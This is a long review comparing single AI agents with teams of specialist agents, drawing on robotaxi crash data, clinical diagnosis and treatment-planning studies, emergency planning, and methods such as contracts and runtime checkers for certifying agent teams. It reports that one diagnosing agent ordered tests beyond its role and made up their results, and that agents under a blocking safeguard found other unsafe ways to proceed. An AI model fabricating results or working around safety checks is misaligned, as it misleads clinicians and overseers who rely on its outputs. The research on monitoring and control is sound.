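The best independent evidence on Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, and reports 81% fewer injury crashes.

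The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes some of the study's limits. Waymo's cars didn't drive on freeways during the period studied, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The cars also often drive empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash.

Waymo's own more recent figures are even better. Waymo (2026) reports 841 fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries, the reduction was 95%.

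These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers where they operate, but weak evidence for any architecture. The insurance institute's data cover 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), and Waymo has changed its software since. The results also varied by city, although the company and its general approach were the same in each. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, according to Streetsblog USA (2026), and in Austin it was above the human rate. Differences in police reporting may explain part of this variation.

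Tesla's robotaxis look much worse, but their crash rate is uncertain and not directly comparable with Waymo's. By mid-January 2026, they had been in 14 crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune compares this with one crash every 229,000 or 500,000 miles for human drivers, depending on the source. With only 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. The crash definitions also differ. Tesla's crashes were not filtered, whereas the insurance researchers discarded about a quarter of Waymo's reported crashes as duplicates or for similar reasons, and then kept only those that a person would normally report to the police.

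Tesla also claims that drivers using its supervised system travel about 986,000 miles between minor collisions, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. That is 17 times the distance for its robotaxis. Both use Tesla's end-to-end approach, so the gap must come largely from other factors, such as the roads, human supervision and the definition of a crash. Tesla's data may also miss some of the worst crashes, because a severe impact can destroy the equipment that reports it, as Senator Markey's office points out.

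The mix of roads also changes over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a commentary critical of Tesla, notes that the share of supervised miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. City driving is harder, so the overall crash rate could rise even if the software stayed the same.

Waymo and Tesla differ in several ways unrelated to modules. Waymo's cars use lidar (which measures distance with lasers), radar and cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. Waymo also uses detailed maps. In *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, Boshouwers notes that in early 2026 Tesla's robotaxis still had human safety monitors, who had presumably prevented some crashes. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless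 mileage, so researchers can't calculate reliable crash rates for the others.

A fair test would run both kinds of software in identical cars, with the same sensors, maps, roads and supervision. Waymo may have come close to this internally. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had failed to meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. He gave no crash or simulation figures for those systems, so outsiders can't check how far they fell short or why.

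## What have comparisons in medicine and emergency planning found?

Medicine allows a more direct comparison than driving, because researchers can give the same case to a team and to a single model. Teams usually beat the average single model in these studies, but the best single model often does as well or better. Most of the tests cover only part of a plan, and few measure severe harm.

### Eighty tasks in one conversation

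A study from the Mount Sinai health system in New York found the largest advantage for a team. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave four language models batches of 5 to 80 unrelated tasks. Each task involved finding research abstracts, extracting details from a discharge note or calculating a drug dose. The single agent received the whole batch in one conversation and could use every tool. In the team, a coordinator sent each task to a separate worker with one tool. The workers were copies of the same model, with the same training but different tools and information.

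With five tasks, the teams got 90.6% right on average and the single agents 73.1%. With 80 tasks, the teams got 65.3% and the single agents 16.6%. The best of the four models, GPT-4.1-mini, fell from 96% to 33.9% as a single agent, while its team never scored below 91.4%.

The team also used far less computation on large batches. At 80 tasks, GPT-4.1-mini used 3.9 million tokens as a single agent and 60,000 as a team, a 65-fold difference. When the number of tasks rose 16-fold, from 5 to 80, the team's token use also rose about 16-fold. The single agent's rose 156-fold, probably because a model reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn. The team was about three times slower than the single agent with 5 tasks but nearly three times faster with 80.

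The single agent probably did poorly because it had to handle dozens of unrelated tasks in one context, which is also Klang and colleagues' explanation. Their main comparison doesn't include a single agent that receives each task in a new conversation. Such an agent would be almost identical to one of the team's workers and would probably do about as well. Two of the weaker models also often failed to return a readable answer to large batches, which may account for part of the collapse in performance.

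The study didn't test planning. Every task had one correct answer, and a program checked for an exact match, so a tenfold overdose counted the same as a wrong date. The title of Mount Sinai's announcement, *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, is therefore much broader than the evidence. A hospital can still apply the study's findings by starting a new conversation for each unrelated request. But it can't split up an evacuation this way, because all 12 patients depend on the same four ambulances.

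### Planning a sequence of tests

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, comes closer to planning because it has to plan which tests to run and revise the plan after each result, though it doesn't plan any treatment. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a few sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. It sees a result only if it asks for it.

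One model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second chooses tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the fifth checks for inconsistencies. The doctors are specialists in role only, and the design resembles a generalist following a checklist as much as a team.

| System, all using OpenAI's o3 | Correct diagnoses | Cost of tests and visits per case |
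|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel with no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, with another to choose the diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel with no budget got about ten more cases right than o3 alone. This gain was not statistically significant, but the cost saving was. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel asked about this before ordering tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. o3 alone suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong.

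The instructions for o3 alone were to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, and they didn't mention cost. A single o3 agent instructed to avoid wasteful tests might have saved much of the same money. The 85.5% result was a significant improvement, but several panels worked on every case, so the budgets were not equal. Computation for o3 cost only about $0.15 per case, so a hospital might be willing to pay for the extra panels.

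Microsoft's headline comparison is with 21 doctors, who averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists and weren't allowed to look anything up. The study also doesn't measure harm. It counts a biopsy's price but not its risk to the patient, and every patient in the set was ill, so it can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

#### A team of top scorers

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams that split diagnosis between separate models, using records of 2,400 real emergency patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. In a team, one agent ordered tests, a second marked laboratory values as high, normal or low, and a third made the diagnosis. A single agent did all three jobs. The agents were general models from 2025 or earlier, and the study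 scored their diagnoses but not their treatment plans.

Bedi and colleagues tested eight models on half the cases and picked the top scorer for each job to form what they call the "Best of Breed" team. They then ran this team, 25 other teams and the eight single agents on 1,190 different cases. Best of Breed got 67.7% of diagnoses right, compared with 75.6% for the best single agent and 77.4% for the best team.

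The failure began with the agent that ordered tests, GPT-4o. It was chosen for its score on covering the recommended kinds of examination with few tests, but that score had almost no correlation with correct diagnosis. In 7.1% of cases it stopped before it had the essential information. The diagnosing agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then sometimes tried to order tests itself, which its role didn't allow, and made up the results. This invention of results occurred in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the best team, which used the same two models in the opposite roles.

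This result is a direct reason for caution about choosing specialists from a library by their individual scores, but it is weaker evidence on whether to use a team at all. When Bedi and colleagues compared every team with every single agent, the team diagnosed more accurately in only 52.9% of comparisons. The best team's lead of 1.8 points over the best single agent also overstates the advantage of teams, because the best team was chosen from 26 and the best single agent from only eight.

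### Which treatment plans could cause harm?

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with "councils" of four models on 100 written eye cases. Each answer had to include a diagnosis and five management steps, so it was a short treatment plan. Council members answered separately and ranked all the answers without knowing which model had written each one. One member, the chair, then wrote the final answer. The members were general models with identical instructions, so none was a specialist.

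A council needs nine model calls for each case (four answers, four reviews and the final version), while a single model needs one. The table shows how often an answer could have harmed the patient.

| Type of model | Council | Average member | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial | 10% | 22.5% | 7% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Fast commercial | 16% | 31.8% | 9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Open | 22% | 38.5% | 28% (Kimi K2) |

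The paper's main claim is that councils reduce harm compared with their average member, but a hospital that could test the models first would not choose an average one. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that a team should be compared with the strongest simpler system that can do the same job. By that standard, the council of fast models was significantly worse than GPT-5.2 alone. The council of leading models was slightly worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, but the gap of three cases in 100 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote a complete management plan in 90% of cases, while the council of leading models did so in 80%. The chair may have diluted a strong answer with weaker ones, much as compromises hurt experts in the team discussions described earlier.

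These rates depend heavily on which model marks the answers. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, used answers written by eye specialists as a reference and found harm in 10% of the leading council's answers. A second judge, o4-mini, found harm in 19%. It also found harm in more of the open council's answers (36%) than in those of its member GLM 4.7 (32%). The two judges agreed only weakly about how severe the harm was.

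The paper's percentages work out to about six severely harmful answers out of 300 from the councils (2.0%) and about 56 out of 1,200 from single models (4.7%). The councils' harmful answers were more often pure omissions, such as a missing urgent treatment, although such omissions occurred in only about 10% of all council answers, compared with 14% for single models. Their share rose because harmful advice fell much further, from about 17% of answers with single models to 6% with councils.

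Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, relied more on human experts. They adapted 100 cases from doctors' real requests for specialist advice. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. A language model matched each AI-written plan to these ratings, and agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. Single models made a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases.

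Wu and colleagues also combined three leading general models in teams. A model could review its own plan, pass it to another model for revision, or merge several independent plans. Teams didn't always help, and gains depended on a strong final reviewer. With the same final reviewer and team size, reviewing another model's plan scored 2.6 points higher than self-review. The score gives a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one, but it is still an average. Larger teams used more computation.

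The strongest result for specialists in this study came from four commercial medical tools rather than an assembled team. The tools search clinical literature before answering, and they outperformed the four best general models. They are specialised by their access to information, and perhaps also by their instructions. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* suggests that access can matter more than training. Gemini 2.5, a general model given treatment guidelines, agreed with a hospital's cancer specialists more often than MedGemma, a medically trained model without the guidelines. The comparison was unequal, and MedGemma might have done better with the same guidelines.

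In a randomised study of 101 doctors, Wu and colleagues found that those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI. But the doctors with access often left out good recommendations from the model, and they scored lower than leading models did alone.

### Radiotherapy and tumour boards

Radiotherapy planning has explicit dose limits because the beam has to destroy a tumour without giving nearby organs too much radiation. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2025), a single agent based on GPT-4.1 repeatedly adjusted these limits in planning software and checked the result. It was given no limit for the pharynx (the throat), so it started with a median dose of 45 gray and tightened the limit when the plan responded well. The study tested whether a generalist can do this work by comparing the agent's plans with those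 used in clinics, so it doesn't show whether a team would do better.

*An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a team for similar work. Two GPT models with different instructions talk to the doctor and evaluate plans. The third agent is a small model, Qwen3-14B, that the developers trained further on examples of plan adjustments, making it one of the few agents in this section that is a specialist by training. They wanted it to follow clinical practice more closely and need fewer rounds of adjustment, which saves time and money. They also note that a doctor's request can contain goals that no single plan could meet, so the planning agent needs to recognise impossible requests.

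For cancer treatment more broadly, researchers have mostly compared single models with tumour boards, where human specialists meet to agree on a patient's treatment. *The imitation game* tested four models on five sarcoma cases that boards at 21 centres had also considered. The best model matched the boards' most common recommendation in three cases, and some of the models' suggestions were potentially harmful. But the boards also disagreed with each other, so a model's recommendation could differ from the most common one without being wrong.

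Expert reviews show more clearly what goes wrong. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* found that models tended to recommend too many steps and more aggressive treatment than the specialists did. In one case, the tumor board thought lymphoma was unlikely in a patient without symptoms and recommended follow-up scans. The model Gemma instead described a treatment-resistant lymphoma that had spread to the nervous system.

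A single model can still be useful as a critic of a human team. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* reports on 17 current patients. The board made its own decision for each patient and then saw advice from two models. For one patient, the advice substantially improved the plan by pointing out a follow-up examination that nobody had done.

### Emergencies and infrastructure

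Direct comparisons are harder to find outside medicine. The closest one in operations concerns a simulated Mars rover. In *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration*, a single agent and a team of specialist agents with a coordinator supported staff on Earth, rather than driving the rover. The team did no better overall, but it cost much more:

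| Model | Tokens per case: single agent / team | Seconds per case: single agent / team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 458 / 2,273 | 2.3 / 11.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 548 / 3,160 | 6.1 / 35.6 |

An extra 30 seconds matters little when staff are reviewing a rover's logs, but it could matter in an air traffic conflict. The overhead can be even larger in medicine, where *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found that agent systems performed modestly better but used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long.

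The best available test of emergency planning compared teams of language model agents with a fixed set of rules, but not with a single model. *Can LLM Agents Solve Collaborative Tasks?* (2025) put the teams in simulated rescues, where they had to divide the work and reach the most urgent victims first. The rule-based system saved 34 victims in total, while the best language model saved an average of 28.5 and the worst saved 20. These were small open models, and newer ones might catch up. Still, a rule-based planner also beat several learned ones in driving research, so a hospital should include a simple program in any comparison.

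*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different part of emergency planning, in which a model has to link tools such as satellite analysis and flood prediction into one workflow. The first mistake was usually choosing the wrong tool or passing incorrect information to a tool. Either mistake could ruin an evacuation plan, for example if the coordinator asked for road conditions in the wrong district.

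*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a single planner that simulates every instruction before issuing it. The planner looks for safe paths for all the aircraft in a sector at once, because resolving a conflict between two aircraft can create another. Air traffic controllers have reviewed early results, but the full evaluation is still under way.

This kind of central planning may not be possible for power grids. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) points out that many older methods assume one coordinator knows the state of the whole system and every agent's goals. If grid operators keep some of that information private, their agents have to negotiate over shared resources.

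### What these studies have in common

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulations, written cases or past records. In such tests, patients don't get worse and ambulances don't break down while the agents are working. The 17-patient tumour board study is an exception, but it didn't include a team of AI agents.

The studies also contain too few severe errors to show which design is safer. Even if a test of 100 cases found no severe harm, the true rate could still be about 3%. Several of the studies don't measure harm at all.

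Most of the teams were made up of general models, often with different instructions, and the single model usually had the same case information as the team. These comparisons therefore mainly test whether discussion, review or a division of labour helps. They provide little evidence about teams whose members each have information the others lack, though that is a hospital's strongest reason to use a team.

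## How can a team assembled for one task be shown to be safe?

Engineers normally test the same system that will later do the work. This is difficult when a coordinator picks a new team for each emergency, because the chosen specialists may never have worked together.

### How many teams are there to test?

A library of 20 specialists yields

20! / (4! × 16!) = 4,845

different teams of four. If the coordinator can also assign four different roles, each team has 24 possible arrangements, which makes 116,280. If each specialist comes in two versions, there are 77,520 teams even before anyone assigns roles.

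A hospital needs about 300 practice evacuations with no violation to be 95% confident that a team breaks a hard constraint in fewer than 1% of plans. Testing all 4,845 teams this way would take about 1.45 million practice evacuations. Updating one specialist changes 969 of the teams. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) advises re-testing any agent after a software update.

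Reid's team, at Australia's Gradient Institute, warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, so testing the 20 specialists separately may not be enough, even though it would be much less work. The report lists six ways such systems can fail: spreading errors, poor communication, shared weaknesses, conformity, wrong assumptions about what other agents know, and conflicting goals. It links only the first to single agents as well. In one invented example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K" on a chart as "105K", and a purchasing agent correctly follows the forecast and orders materials for 105,000 units.

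Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually moving to situations where mistakes could do more harm. A hospital could first test the team on past evacuations, then run drills, then let the team advise staff in a real emergency. Staged testing only works if the team stays the same throughout, so the hospital might approve ten standing teams and forbid the coordinator from assembling any others. Approving those ten would take about 3,000 practice evacuations.

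A mathematical proof also shows that separate tests are not enough. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) treats a system as a set of abilities, with rules for which abilities together produce a new one. Suppose one agent can read patient records and another can send messages outside the hospital. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can. The proof needs only three abilities and one rule that combines two of them. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, 42.6% contained a rule of this kind, though most such combinations are presumably harmless.

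Spera admits that the underlying mathematics is old. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method, so the paper's broader claims need independent checking. One practical result is that a program can quickly work out everything a given team can do, provided somebody has written down all the rules. The hospital could run this check on each new team just before using it.

### Contracts between specialists

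Assume-guarantee contracts are a more general engineering method for reasoning about combinations. Each contract specifies what a part must do if its inputs meet stated assumptions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. If the policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the agent must stay within the authorised limit.

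For the evacuation, two of the contracts might read:

| Part | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet specialist | The vehicle records are up to date | Every ambulance on its list is available |
| Coordinator | It has a correct list of ventilated patients and a correct list of available ambulances | Every ventilated patient travels in an ambulance with a ventilator |

The clinical specialist supplies the first list and the fleet specialist the second, so the contracts appear to fit together. But the coordinator's promise doesn't follow from its assumptions, because even with two correct lists the coordinator can put a ventilated patient in an ordinary ambulance. It must also assume that the fleet list shows which ambulances have a working ventilator. Once a developer adds this assumption, a program can detect that no specialist promises it and reject the team before planning starts.

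Contracts therefore divide the safety argument into two parts. Developers check once, for each specialist, that its promise follows from its assumptions. For each new team, a program checks that each assumption is covered by some member's promise. The second check is quick, so nobody has to run it on all 4,845 teams in advance.

Some guarantees depend on each other. The fleet specialist might guarantee that it won't reassign an ambulance if the coordinator releases it on time, while the coordinator guarantees that it will release the ambulance on time if nobody reassigns it. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows this circular reasoning. Each agent may rely on the others' guarantees while it meets its own, and a local "shield" restricts its actions.

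Contracts also show what to recheck after a change. An assurance case is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence and to whoever is responsible for it. When a condition changes, engineers can follow the links from that condition to every contract that relies on it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment provider that changes its access policy. For the hospital, the change might be a new format for the fleet records.

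The promises of a language model hold only with some probability, but probabilities can be combined too. If four specialists and a coordinator each keep their promise in 99% of evacuations, and the promises fit together, the plan is safe in at least

1 − 5 × 0.01 = 95%

of evacuations, whether or not the failures are related. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use the same kind of bound for three layers of checks around a single agent. They leave teams as an open problem, partly because one agent's messages can mislead another even when no single instruction looks harmful.

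### Why contracts are hard to write for language models

A coordinator needs a guarantee that a report includes everything that matters. A program can't easily check this, though it can check whether the ventilator field is filled in.

Having a language model translate the hospital's rules into a formal language is also risky. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. The survey gives its lowest certainty rating to most of its main findings, each of which rests on one or two studies.

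The probabilities are also hard to measure. Bensalem and colleagues argue that standard statistical guarantees don't apply directly, because a model can respond differently to the same request and each step depends on the previous ones. If a developer replaces the underlying model, the contracts can stay the same, but someone has to measure how often the new model keeps them.

### What a safety standard requires of a split

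ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. A developer can divide a level D requirement between two elements built to level B, but only if each could satisfy it alone and the two are sufficiently independent. For example, two separate controllers might each be able to cut engine power when the driver brakes. The developer has to show that no single fault can disable both and that a failure in one can't spread to the other.

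A team of specialists usually divides the work differently. Neither the clinical nor the fleet specialist can enforce the ventilator rule alone, because each has only half the facts. Under the standard's logic, splitting the evacuation between them earns no safety credit.

A better split would have the coordinator plan within the rule while a separate program reads the fleet records and blocks any departure that breaks the rule. The program must not rely on the coordinator's summary of the records, or it would repeat the coordinator's mistake. The program also shouldn't use the same language model as the coordinator, since copies of a model tend to make the same errors.

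### A simple checker that can overrule the planner

The separate program can be far simpler than the planner. In one established design, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system while a simple monitor checks it. If the system is about to leave the region in which a simple backup controller can keep it safe, the monitor switches control to the backup. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the backup thoroughly.

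In the evacuation, the checker has to look ahead. Suppose v ventilated patients and n patients in total are still waiting, with w waves left. Two ambulances have ventilators and four are available, so the checker needs

v ≤ 2w and n ≤ 4w.

At the start, v is 4, n is 12 and w is 3, so both conditions hold. If the first wave takes four patients who are not ventilated, v is still 4 and the two remaining waves are just enough to move the ventilated patients. If the second wave also takes no ventilated patients, only two of the four can leave in the third. The checker therefore has to block that second wave, even though every patient in it would be in a suitable ambulance.

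Stopping the ambulances would not be safe either. If the checker held all four for an hour, 12 patients would be waiting with room for eight. The checker needs a backup plan it can use immediately, such as putting ventilated patients in the two equipped ambulances and other patients in the remaining two.

Xiao and colleagues built a similar checker, ContrAgent, which sits between an agent and its tools. It turns each contract into a small program that can block a tool call without using a language model. On four benchmarks, it performed competitively with other safeguards, including language models used as judges, and its live checks were much faster. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with a company, Sponsio Labs.

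ContrAgent can immediately block a refund that has no approval. But if a rule requires an eventual response to a request, the checker can't report a failure until the session ends. "Evacuate all 12 patients" is a rule of this second kind. The two inequalities make it enforceable because checking them before each wave leaves shows whether the goal is still possible.

Blocking individual actions can also stop an agent from finishing its task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that used tools to carry out transactions. A safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. The survey calls this the "verifier tax" and bases the claim on that one study.

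Bensalem and colleagues argue that one checker can't cover everything, because the necessary facts become available at different times. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. Before it moves, one layer checks the plan against the instructions and rules. A second layer checks current conditions and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A third monitors the robot as it moves and pauses it if a resident enters the corridor. Similarly, the hospital could check the plan when the coordinator writes it, the equipment before departure and the patient during the journey. Bensalem and colleagues propose the three-layer design but don't test it in practice.

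### Who has authority, and who answers for the result?

A checker needs authority to stop the team, and someone has to be accountable for what the team does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, sets out rules for both. An agent that passes on part of its task should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. The fleet specialist, for example, could read vehicle records but not dispatch ambulances. In high-stakes work, permissions should last only as long as the task, and the system should withdraw them automatically if an agent behaves suspiciously.

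Tomašev and colleagues also propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, the agent must split the task further. This could backfire in the hospital. The fleet specialist's task, "list the available ambulances", was easy to verify and done correctly, but that doesn't show that the combined plan is safe, so the plan needs its own check.

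In this scheme, each agent is responsible for the work it delegates. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, B must verify C's work and answer to A for any failure. In a long chain, the person who made the original request can't inspect every step. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. A software agent can't pay compensation, so the first option works only if a company or insurer will pay on its behalf.

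Asking a person has its own risks. If the duty manager gets one minute to approve a plan for 12 patients, the manager has little real control but may take the blame. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", a term from earlier research. They suggest requiring a justification for uncertain or critical decisions and letting routine ones through, because people who get too many requests would approve everything without reading it. They do not test any of these proposals on a working team in the paper.

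### Is one generalist easier to test?

With a generalist, there is only one system to test instead of 4,845 teams. After an update, the hospital would need to repeat one set of tests, and staff could run the same model through every stage from simulation to live use.

The number of possible inputs is still very large. If each of 12 patients may or may not need a ventilator, and each of four ambulances may or may not have one, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. Ten roads that may be open or closed raise the total to about 67 million. A team faces the same situations, so it shares this disadvantage with the generalist.

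The hospital can estimate an average failure rate without testing every combination. Three hundred evacuations drawn at random give as good an estimate for 67 million combinations as for 65,536, as long as they resemble the emergencies that will occur. They provide much less information about rare combinations and none about kinds of emergency that the test designers left out.

Formal proof can't close this gap in general. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) show that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that can run arbitrary programs, whether the agent will ever run a dangerous one. The proof uses an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting the danger requires predicting whether the first program will finish, which is the halting problem and has no general solution. If memory and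 running time are limited, the question can be answered, but answering it can take an impractical amount of computation.

This result matters less for a planner that can only assign patients to ambulances. The checker can examine each assignment before anyone carries it out, so it doesn't have to predict what the planner will do.

A more practical worry is that an agent may learn to act safely on familiar tasks but fail to do so on new ones. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained single agents to imitate a teacher that either followed safety requirements or ignored them. The table shows how far each agent's actions were from its teacher's, not accident rates, and the two settings use different scales.

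| Agent | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids dangerous areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Language model managing customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language model managing customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

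In the customer-records test, the agents imitated the safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the error rose by more than half for the agent with the safe teacher but barely rose for the one with the unsafe teacher.

Slutzky and colleagues argue that safe behaviour is harder to learn because it can change more sharply when the task changes slightly. In the evacuation, for example, if one of the two ventilators breaks, a planner that ignores equipment can keep the same plan, but a safe planner has to switch from giving a valid plan to reporting that none exists.

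They prove a version of this for a simple class of control problems, using the Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast the best response can change as the task changes. In the simplest one-dimensional case, with the other settings equal to 1, the constant for safe control is at least 1/(6a) times the constant for control that ignores safety, where a is the share of the system's current state that carries over to the next step. If a is 0.02, safe control is at least 8.3 times as sensitive, but if a is 0.2, the bound is 0.83, which doesn't show that safe control is more sensitive. In simulations, however, the estimated sensitivity of safe control was consistently higher, even where the proof gave no guarantee.

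The language model in these tests was small, with about 1 billion weights, and it learned only by imitation. A frontier generalist trained in other ways might do better. Slutzky and colleagues didn't test teams. Specialists might have an advantage because each covers a narrower range of tasks, but the coordinator would still have to combine their work in situations it had never seen. With either design, a hospital could measure the problem by leaving some kinds of emergency, such as floods, out of all training and practice, then counting violations in only those emergencies.
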